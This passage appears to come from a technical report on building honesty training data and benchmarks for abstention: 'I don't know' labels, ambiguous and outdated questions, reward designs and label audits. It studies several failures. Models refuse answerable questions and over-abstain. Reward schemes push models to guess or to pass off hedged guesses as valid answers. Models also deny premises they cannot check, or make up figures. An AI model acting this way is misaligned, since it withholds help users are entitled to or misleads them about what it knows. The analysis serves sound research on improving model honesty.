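A good argument for the marker is that training a model to answer underspecified questions rewards it for being precise without enough information. Suppose a passage lists an oat bar at 190 calories, and the question asks only how many calories the bar has. The recipe may differ between countries and change from year to year, so the question doesn't determine the number. A model trained to reply "190" might then guess figures for other products. Some unsupported guesses could also be dangerous. A user asking whether a product is under recall is better off with no answer than with one from an old record.

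The argument against it is that the same marker is also used when the model doesn't know the answer. The review assesses the question and never tests the model, so a model that knows a country's current policy gets the same target as one that has never encountered it. The developers also keep abstentions on clear questions, where the marker means that the sampled model didn't produce the fact. Training therefore teaches the model to give the same response when it lacks the fact and when the question leaves the answer open. Ren and colleagues found that models already confuse these two cases.

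The developers intend the source-specific questions to teach abstention and the well-posed ones to teach recall. A model could learn much of this pattern from the wording alone, by abstaining whenever a question asks for a current figure without a date. It would then be more cautious about such questions but wouldn't learn much about the gaps in its own knowledge. If the labels come from sampling a different model than the one being trained, the abstentions on well-posed questions also reflect that other model's gaps. This mismatch lowered truthfulness in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

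Answering "I don't know" is also less helpful to the user. Someone who asks for a country's minimum wage could be helped by last year's figure with its date, or by a question about which region they mean.

Elsewhere in the project, the developers handle unclear questions differently. When a language model writes questions about long documents, its instructions rule out questions whose answers could change as more text is added. For problems in machine-learning theory, a solver reports ambiguous readings, and the pipeline adds the missing assumption or specifies the intended reading. Some web-browsing tasks have deliberately vague goals that require clarification.

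The stored metadata lets a builder reverse the IDK decision. A builder could add the collection date to a question, test whether the model knows the original answer, and train it to give a dated answer if it does. For the oat bar, asking for the country would be a better target. The developers' account of this data doesn't compare models trained with and without the relabeled questions, so it doesn't show how many guesses the marker prevents or how many useful answers it suppresses.

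Other researchers have trained models to ask for clarification, explain why they decline to answer, or give several answers. These methods improve how a model handles an unclear question, but none rewards it for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a clear one.

### Asking what the user means

Kim and colleagues trained models to ask for clarification when a question seemed ambiguous to the model itself. They rejected choosing one answer because it may miss what the user meant, and listing every answer because there are often too many.

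Half of the training examples were questions the model already handled correctly, and the other half were questions it perceived as ambiguous. One version of the method used clarification requests from a prewritten list. In the other, the model compared the question with its own more specific rewrite and asked about the difference. For the question about the length of *Brave New World*, it asked which edition the user meant.

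The table shows F1 scores for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The TriviaQA questions include some that GPT-4o made ambiguous, and the time-dependent questions come from SituatedQA.

| Method | Training examples | TriviaQA, clear | TriviaQA, ambiguous | Time-dependent set, clear | Time-dependent set, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| Prompt that explains how to handle ambiguity | 0 | 26.3 | 48.4 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
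| Training on all annotated examples | 10,036 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| Training on perceived ambiguity, prewritten requests | 1,382 | 70.7 | 83.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Training on perceived ambiguity, generated requests | 1,382 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 43.3 | 40.7 |

Training helped, and a small set of well-chosen examples worked better than the full annotated set. But the gains on clear questions look larger than they are, because the score for those questions also falls whenever the model answers an ambiguous one. Suppose half the questions are ambiguous and a model answers 50 percent of the clear ones correctly. It scores 33 if it answers everything and 50 if it asks for clarification on every ambiguous question, even though its answers to the clear questions are the same.

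The much lower scores on the time-dependent set suggest that training on general ambiguity doesn't teach a model to reliably notice when a question lacks a date. A builder would probably need training examples made for that purpose.

Too many requests for clarification would annoy users, much as too many refusals would. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often a trained model requested clarification of clear questions that it had answered correctly before training. Their method had the lowest rate of the training methods they compared.

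However, their training data has no "I don't know" response. It leaves out questions that the model got wrong and didn't treat as ambiguous, which would include many of the questions it doesn't know the answer to. A model trained this way could still guess when the Ashby Fen library opened, or needlessly ask which library the user means.

Asking the user to clarify a question can also waste their time. If the model knows neither team's playoff history, the user has to specify a team only to learn that the model can't help. A builder can avoid this by training the model to ask only when it knows the answer under at least one reading.

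### Declining with a reason

*Abstain-R1* trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say "I don't know" and then explain what prevents an answer. It excludes questions whose meaning is unclear and focuses on those that lack information, contain a false premise or have no known answer. One example asks for the value of *x*² + *y* but gives a condition only for *x*, so a useful response points out that *y* is undefined.

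The model first learned from 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It was then trained on questions, about 30 percent of which were unanswerable. A second model compared the first model's explanations with a reference explanation. Apart from one point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

| Question | Correct answer | Any other answer | "I don't know" with the right reason | "I don't know" without it |
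|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that lacks the fact does best by guessing. If it has no idea of the answer but could explain any flaw in the question, abstaining scores better on average than guessing only when the chance of a flaw is above one half. If it is sure what the answer would be, the chance has to exceed two thirds. The reward therefore trains the model to say "I don't know" when a question is likely to be flawed and discourages it from saying so when it only lacks the answer.

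The next table gives results, in percent, on about 2,900 test questions. Each of the middle rows changes one part of the training.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No worked examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
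| No reward for the right reason | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The worked examples did most to teach the model to give reasons. Removing them cut the share of correct reasons from 55.1 to 8.5 percent, while removing the reward for reasons cut it only to 50.2 percent. This suggests that builders of honesty data can use well-worded examples to teach a model to explain its refusals.

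Some models can already identify what is missing, but say so more often when the prompt includes examples showing that users want to be told. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right reason for 60.1 percent of the unanswerable questions when its prompt included five examples, only one of them unanswerable, compared with 30.7 percent without the examples.

Of these experiments, the one in the second row comes closest to testing over-refusal. Compared with training on answerable questions alone, including unanswerable ones raised refusals of answerable questions from 0.5 to 20.4 percent and lowered correct answers from 67.5 to 57.2 percent. That is a large drop in performance, but the original model already refused 18.8 percent of the answerable questions. Most of the gap in refusals therefore arose because training on answerable questions alone nearly eliminated them.

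These figures can't be applied directly to ambiguous, outdated or disputed questions. The refusals that *Abstain-R1* rewards are mostly justified, because nobody could answer the questions from the information given. Marking the Giants question "I don't know" could do more harm, because the model may know the answer. Measuring that harm would require training the same model with and without such questions and comparing how often each version refuses clear ones, which none of these experiments did.

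### Giving several answers

In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues trained models to return every valid answer they could find with a search tool. The researchers added alternative answers to 19.0 percent of 49,938 training questions. People who checked a sample of 100 alternatives agreed with 96 percent.

The reward depends on F1, which here combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of stored answers that it found. If at least one answer matches, the reward is

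*R* = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1).

A properly formatted response with no correct answer gets a reward of 0.1. If a question has two valid answers, a model gets 0.87 for giving one of them and 1 for giving both. If the reward accepted only one of the two answers, a model that gave the other would get no credit for it.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a comparison model on the same questions using only the original reference answers. The table shows F1 scores as percentages for models with 7 billion parameters.

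| Test questions | One reference answer in training | Several answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Average of four sets that require several steps | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AmbigQA | 44.6 | 48.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.2 | 67.8 |

The improvement was largest on MuSiQue, where 27.6 percent of the training questions had alternative answers, and smallest on TriviaQA, whose questions tend to be well specified. For 3-billion-parameter models, the average on the four harder sets rose from 35.8 to 43.1 percent. Accepting several answers therefore removed an error from the training signal.

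But the reward also encourages a model to hedge. Suppose a model gives 1907 a 60 percent chance and 1911 a 40 percent chance of being the year the Ashby Fen library opened. If it answers only 1907, its expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it lists both years, one of them is right, so F1 is two thirds and the reward is 0.87. With two candidates, listing both has the higher expected reward unless the model is more than about 85 percent sure of one.

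"I don't know" scores 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can learn to present two guesses as two valid answers. The search tool should reduce this risk because the model can look for evidence, but honesty data usually concerns what a model knows without searching. The 7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 1.51 answers per question, which doesn't show how many of the extra answers were hedges.

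Stating which interpretation of the question each answer fits helps the user and makes it harder for the model to hedge. Min and colleagues' original AmbigQA task requires this, with a separate, clearly worded question for every answer. A model can easily match one season to the football Giants and another to the baseball Giants, but to match 1907 and 1911 to different questions, it would have to invent a distinction between two libraries.

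A complete list of answers can still teach a model to state things it doesn't know, because it may know the answer under only some of the readings. The target should therefore give the answers the model knows and say that it doesn't know the others. A model that knows only the football answer, for example, should give the football season and say that it doesn't know the baseball one.

### Admitting a limit or denying that something exists

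A dated answer suits a question whose answer may have changed. For example, a model can learn to reply that, as of June 2023, Milan was the next Winter Olympics host, and that this may have changed. Training it to give the current answer could teach it to state a fact it had no chance to learn. Training it to say "I don't know" would teach it to withhold an answer it has, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do in Li and colleagues' test.

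The builder should take the date from a dated history rather than from a model, because models often get such dates wrong. The training data should also include facts that don't change, stated without dates, or the model may learn to hedge on facts such as the boiling point of water.

Sometimes the model has no older answer to give because the question is about something new. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested such cases in *DECLINECRAFT* using *Minecraft*, a video game that regularly adds new items. They wrote 300 questions about features documented after March 2025 and 700 about older ones, and gave them to 27 models, testing some both with and without reasoning.

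One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the item was too new for the models and for the wiki pages they could search. Gemma 4 31B answered that the pages didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed. Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of eight points. Qwen3 32B replied that the item wasn't recognized in the game and would therefore provide zero points, then gave the figure for golden horse armor.

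Thakur and colleagues call the last response a premise denial. It makes a claim about the game that the model cannot check, though it can sound cautious. A user told only that the model lacks the information can look elsewhere, but one told that the item doesn't exist may stop looking, and another program that relies on the answer may record zero. The denial would be unjustified even if it were true, because an item's absence from old sources doesn't show that it is missing today.

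Without access to the wiki, models denied the premise in 32.4 percent of their responses to the unanswerable questions and admitted that they lacked the answer in 17.1 percent. When given five passages from the older wiki pages, they denied the premise in 13.8 percent and admitted that they lacked the answer in 56.4 percent.

Reasoning made the problem worse when the models had no passages. Across 13 models that could run with or without reasoning, switching it on turned 372 admissions into denials and 51 denials into admissions. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether such a reminder would help. It is also unclear how far results from one game apply to subjects such as law or medicine.

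Training on honesty data can accidentally teach a model to deny a question's premise without support. A filter that accepts any response without a definite answer will keep these denials as examples of good abstention. Searching for a phrase such as "I don't have that information" isn't enough, because some models write it and then deny the premise. Such responses caused most of the disagreements between Thakur and colleagues' automatic judge and their human annotators. Builders should therefore check separately for unsupported denials and remove them.

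Training targets should keep corrections of premises that are actually false. If a question assumes that Detroit won an Olympic bid, a model that knows the history should say that it didn't. For a question about copper horse armor in Minecraft, a better target answer would say that the model has no information about the item and that the game may have added it after the training cutoff.

General training in abstention can also make models attempt fewer answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues found this in all three models they tested that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, including the one from *Abstain-R1*. All three admitted ignorance more often than the models they started from. Trust-Align 3B was the most extreme case. Fine-tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it admitted ignorance from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the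 answerable ones. The gain came mainly from answering less, and there was little sign that the models had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer's own rules also limit the choice of response. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

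A bare "I don't know" is a poor fit for that value when the model knows the answer to every reading of the question. The revised Spec also has a subsection on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants. If a user has just asked about a quarterback, the model doesn't need to ask which Giants they mean.

An August 2026 update was more relevant to the copper armor problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

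The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed ambiguity and disputes more directly. The headings Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions when appropriate, expressing uncertainty and assuming an objective point of view. OpenAI has since changed some default behaviors, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

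Stating an assumption is a useful compromise between asking the user what they meant and simply answering. If the model begins with "Assuming you mean the football team", the user gets an answer at once and can see how to correct the model if it chose the wrong reading. This works best when one reading is much more likely than the others.

OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article compares the revision to Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its models.

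### Matching the response to the question and the model

A good target response depends on what is wrong with the question and on what the model knows. The table lists suggested responses for the three confounds.

| Question | If the model has the knowledge | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs? | Give the season for each team, with a date | Say that the name could mean either team and that it doesn't know the answer for either |
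| What city is the next Winter Olympics in? | Give the host as of a stated date and say that it may have changed | Say that the answer depends on the date and that it doesn't know the host |
| Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages? | Give the main positions, their support and how scholars view them | Say that the name is disputed and that it can't describe the arguments reliably |

When a question has too many readings to list, asking for the missing detail is better than answering each one. The training target for a disputed question should contain specific arguments. Otherwise, "people disagree about this" will become a stock response like "I don't know".

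These targets take more work than a single marker because the builder has to test each reading, date or position separately. An easier compromise is to use two fixed responses, one for a missing fact and one for a question that leaves the answer open. A builder with a dataset like K2-Horizon's could use the stored review results to choose between them. The builder would then keep the plain "I don't know" for questions like the one about the Ashby Fen library, where the model lacks the fact.

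## How can a builder check that the separation worked?

The most direct way to check the sorting is to label each question twice, once as originally worded and once in a clear version, and find out why any labels differ. This works only if the builder does the steps in the right order.

### Six steps and their order

1. Screen the wording of every question for ambiguity, a missing date or a dispute.
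2. Rewrite the flagged questions into clear versions, one for each reading or date, without showing the rewriter the reference answer.
3. Sample the model's answers to the clear versions.
4. Score those answers against references that list every correct answer and when it was valid.
5. Compare the new labels with the labels from the original wording.
6. Have people check a sample of the labels that changed and a smaller sample of those that didn't.

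Screening comes before sampling because a model that always reads an ambiguous question the same way gives matching answers, which would never lead the builder to check the question.

The screen works better with a checklist. Su and Cardie sort ambiguities by what the question leaves unspecified, including the time, the place, the version of a work, which of several things with the same name it means, and the scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The models they tested attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did and to scope much less often, so a screening prompt should include a question about scope. Expert review also helps. Language researchers reviewed every item in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set of factual questions, and found many easily overlooked problems of clarity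 and timing. They revised some questions about dates to specify whether the answer should be a year, a month or a day.

Disputes over facts are harder to screen for because a question's wording can be clear even when its answer is disputed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version of SimpleQA, had to compare sources, and reconciling the conflicts reduced the set by 12 percent, from 1,218 questions to 1,073. A builder therefore needs to search the sources to screen for these disputes.

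The rewriter shouldn't be given the reference answer, because it may change the question to fit the answer. Huang and colleagues instructed their rewriter to make sure that the reference answer would settle the new question "without dispute", which helps explain how a question about the Championship became one about the Premier League. They also gave it the classifier's explanation of what was unclear, which is safe to include if the classifier wasn't given the answer either.

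*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that can be used to check a rewrite. The rewritten question must have exactly one correct answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. The Premier League rewrite fails the second condition if the original question meant the English Championship.

Tang and colleagues also treat two clarifications as equivalent if they have the same answer. That suits their purpose but not knowledge labeling. If both Giants teams had last reached the playoffs in the same year, their rule would merge the two readings. A builder should keep them separate, because a model might know only one of the facts.

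The reference answers are not used until the fourth step, when a person or a second model matches each stored answer to the reading and date it fits. If a reading has no stored answer, the builder has to add a new reference or leave the reading out.

### Interpreting the changed labels

Some labels change by chance, even when the question isn't rewritten. If a model gives the right answer half the time and the threshold τ is 0.5, two separate runs of ten samples produce different labels 47 percent of the time. The builder should therefore label each question twice in its original wording and count how many labels change.

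As a second control, a builder can rewrite some questions that were already clear. This shows how many changes come from hints in the rewrites. The remaining changes can have several causes.

| Label from the original wording | Label from the clear version | Likely cause | What people should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Known | A different reading or an outdated reference hid the model's knowledge | Does the rewrite give away part of the answer? |
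| Known | Unknown | The model had matched by luck, or the rewrite is harder | Does the rewrite still ask the same thing? |
| Either | Known on some readings only | One label covered several facts | Would users mean each of these readings? |
| Either | The same | The wording made no difference, or the screen missed a problem | Is the question really clear? |

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to screen 1,749 fact-checking items for ambiguity and wrong labels. Five of its researchers then examined the 344 flagged items by hand and classified 159 as ambiguous. Their agreement was only 52.4 percent, and they treated the items they disagreed on as potentially ambiguous. At least two people should therefore judge each question, and the builder should record their disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

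### Why an automatic filter is not enough

Stopping after the first step and deleting whatever the screen flags can remove many usable questions and leave some ambiguous ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous and that the screen classifies 77 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 154 of the ambiguous questions but also 184 of the 800 clear ones. Over half of the 338 deleted questions are therefore usable, and the remaining 662 include 46 ambiguous ones.

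The 77 percent is the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' classifier on expert-labeled questions. It doesn't show how the errors divide between clear and ambiguous questions. On TriviaQA, the error rate can't be 23 percent for both kinds, because the classifier would then have flagged 23 percent of the clear questions and a larger share of the ambiguous ones. It flagged only 15.9 percent of the sample.

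Fewer false alarms don't necessarily make the deletions more accurate, because ambiguous questions may also be rarer. If *a* is the share of ambiguous questions, *d* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of clear questions that it flags, then

share flagged = *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

The TriviaQA rows in the next table give the value of *a* from the formula for two possible values of *f*, assuming *d* is still 77 percent.

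| Per 1,000 questions | False alarms (*f*) | Ambiguous | Ambiguous and flagged | Clear and flagged | Clear share of flagged | Ambiguous and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 23% | 200 | 154 | 184 | 54% | 46 of 662 |
| TriviaQA, more false alarms | 10% | 88 | 68 | 91 | 57% | 20 of 841 |
| TriviaQA, fewer false alarms | 5% | 151 | 117 | 42 | 27% | 35 of 841 |

Both TriviaQA rows are consistent with the observed 15.9 percent, so a builder would need human labels for a sample of the questions to tell which row is more accurate.

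A larger general model isn't necessarily a better filter. GPT-4.1 would flag 151 of the 200 ambiguous questions in the first example and 414 of the 800 clear ones, at the rates Su and Cardie measured for it on AmbigQA.

A builder can't use a filter to check its own results either. When Huang and colleagues ran their classifier on the rewritten questions, it still labeled at least about 14 percent of them underspecified in every dataset. Some of those rewrites may have failed, and others may have been wrongly flagged, but the classifier's label is the same in both cases.

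The filter's mistakes do less harm if flagged questions are rewritten instead of deleted. A clear question usually stays clear after a needless rewrite, as long as the rewriter doesn't invent a distinction. To find the ambiguous questions that the filter missed, people have to read some of the unflagged ones. In the first example, a random sample of 100 of the 662 unflagged questions would contain about seven ambiguous ones.

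### What AbstentionBench measures

After training, a builder may want to test the model on an existing benchmark. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) is the broadest, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Each question is labeled according to whether a model should abstain, but the rule for assigning that label depends on the dataset.

| Kind of question | Example dataset | When a model should abstain |
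|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Known-Unknown Questions | The answer lies in the future or the problem is unsolved |
| Underspecified intent | SituatedQA, questions about places | The question leaves out a location, such as the country |
| Underspecified context | MediQ, medical questions | The researchers removed the details about the patient |
| Outdated | FreshQA | The answer changed between the versions of October 28 and December 18, 2024 |
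| Subjective | MoralChoice, moral dilemmas | People have no generally accepted choice |

Questions with false premises are another group. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded SituatedQA's questions about time, reasoning that these usually have several answers and so don't call for abstention.

These labels are the same for every model, which is a problem when facts change. The researchers chose the two FreshQA versions to fit the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. If an answer changed in early 2024, the question counts as answerable even for a model whose training data ended in 2023.

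A more serious problem for a builder is the definition of abstention. A language model judges each response and is instructed to count it as abstaining if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, answers each reading, presents several perspectives, or gives an answer with a warning about its date. A model that says "I don't know" to the Giants question gets the same credit as one that gives the season for each team. An honest "I don't know" about the Ashby Fen library would count as a mistake, because the question has an answer.

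The four responses in this example show how far the score can diverge from what a builder wants. The model in the last column has learned to output "I don't know" whenever the wording is vague and to guess otherwise.

| Question | Does the model know? | Good response | This model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of June 2023, when did the New York Giants football team last reach the playoffs? | Yes | The season | The season |
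| In what year did the library in Ashby Fen open? | No | "I don't know" | A guess |
| When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs? | Yes, for both teams | The season for each team, with a date | "I don't know" |
| When did the library open? | No | Point out that the question doesn't name a library | "I don't know" |

Under AbstentionBench's rules, this model would get perfect precision and recall for abstention, even though only its first response is good, because it abstains on both vague questions and on neither of the two clear ones.

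An average over different kinds of question can hide further differences. Recall is the share of should-abstain questions on which a model abstained. The highest average recall in the study was 0.71, for Qwen2.5 32B, but recall on single datasets ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The average was 0.43 for s1.1, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports results by kind of question for a smaller selection of the questions. Accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.72 on questions with unknown answers but between 0.17 and 0.42 on those with underspecified context. That selection contained no outdated questions, so a good total on it would not measure how well a model handles them.

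The judge also introduces some error. It agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of responses, and its prompt includes the should-abstain label, which could bias its verdicts toward the label despite a warning that the label may be wrong.

### An audit of the benchmark's labels

Some of AbstentionBench's labels are doubtful. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, from June 2026, audits 35,641 of its questions in an appendix. The researchers ran four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the questions. They counted a label as suspicious if all four models answered when the label called for abstaining, or all four abstained when it called for answering. By this standard, 10.7 percent of the labels were suspicious, but the share varied greatly between datasets.

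| Dataset | Questions | Suspicious labels | Main problem the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | 1,367 | 32.6% | The prompt demands a choice and forbids replies such as "I cannot" |
| MediQ | 2,807 | 32.5% | Many questions remain answerable without the patient's details |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 3,247 | 17.2% | The original labels are inconsistent |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 3,500 | 11.1% | Some altered questions still have an answer in the passage |
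| SituatedQA | 632 | 7.4% | Not examined in detail |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 2,421 | 0.9% | Not examined in detail |

One question in Known-Unknown Questions asks how new technology for reaching extreme ocean depths will affect marine archaeology. The dataset labels it as a question to abstain from, but a model can reasonably discuss access and preservation. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that annotators altered so that the accompanying passage would no longer answer them. One asks how many network technologies existed before 1973, and its passage still gives the answer, about twenty. A question in MediQ asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers mastectomy as an option, so a model can answer it without the missing details about the patient.

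A label flagged as suspicious may still be correct, because all four models had been through the paper's own training method and may share mistakes. Under an ordinary prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model abstained on only 51.8 percent of the questions that called for it, and four models that answer too readily will often agree against a correct label. The audit also misses any wrong label that at least one of the models follows. The 17.2 percent for Known-Unknown Questions could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of errors, and the paper gives examples of bad labels but no count of confirmed ones. FreshQA wasn't in the copy of the benchmark that was audited, so the audit provides little evidence about outdated facts.

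The researchers then rescored five versions of the 14-billion-parameter model without MoralChoice and MediQ, and F1 for abstention rose by 3.0 to 9.0 points. They argue that bad labels had hidden differences between training methods, but the gap in recall between the best and worst version grew only from 12.6 to 13.7 points when the prompt encouraged abstention. One would also expect scores to rise after removing the datasets on which similar models most often contradicted the labels.

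A builder who lets models vote on which labels to correct runs the same risk of adjusting the test to fit the models. So the people who check labels in the sixth step should judge each question before they see the model's answers or either label.

### Tests that could show success

A better test, modeled on the four questions about the Giants and the library, would ask each question in a vague and a clear form and cover both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. The matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?* would be a good starting point. The builder should give credit for each vague and clear pair only if both responses are good. A model that always answers, or always says "I don't know", would then fail every pair. The same design works for time-sensitive facts, with one version that states a date and one that doesn't.

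It also helps to score whether a model detects a problem with a question separately from how it responds. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one judge to decide whether a response detects that the question lacks a necessary condition, and another to decide whether it abstains. A model that detects the missing condition and answers anyway needs different training from one that never detects it.

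Asking a model why it can't answer doesn't seem to change how often it declines. On one dataset in Ren and colleagues' UA-Bench, two models declined about as often when they had to say whether the question or their own ability was the problem as when they could only say "I don't know". A builder can therefore add this choice to an existing test and should report the two scores separately.

Tang and colleagues go further and make the correct response depend on what each model knows. They give the model each annotated clarification of an ambiguous question and record which answers it reliably produces. The model should abstain if it can produce none of them, answer if it can produce one, and ask for clarification if it can produce several. The score averages accuracy over the three cases, so a model that always chooses the same response scores one third.

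This standard is hard to meet. Most of the existing ambiguity measures tested performed close to chance at detecting whether a model knew two or more of a question's answers, although earlier work had found that the measures could detect ambiguous questions. A filter that does well on AmbigQA's labels may therefore be useless for deciding which questions a model can answer in more than one way.

CircleClar has the model list every plausible answer, write a clarification of the question that leads to each one, and answer each clarified question afresh. It keeps only the answers that the model gives again. On AmbigQA with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised F1 for finding the answers the model could give from 24.5, for a single list, to 46.3. For GPT-5.5, F1 rose only from 46.9 to 49.3.

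An error passes this check if the model repeats it consistently, so CircleClar can't replace reference answers. The model also has the candidate answer when it writes each clarification, so the clarification could contain hints. Annotation errors in AmbigQA may explain some of the low scores. Tang and colleagues made a corrected set of 100 questions, AmbigQA-HQ, which a builder could use as a small but cleaner test.

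To find out whether the corrected labels improve a model, a builder would have to train the same base model twice, once on the labels from the original wording and once on the corrected ones. Both datasets should contain the same number of "I don't know" examples, since a larger number makes a model refuse more regardless of the labels. The builder would then ask both models clear questions on the affected subjects, such as the playoff seasons of named teams. If the correction worked, the second model should answer more of the questions that the base model could answer and still say "I don't know" when asked what year the library in Ashby Fen opened. If it also starts guessing the year, the new labels have only made it less likely to refuse.
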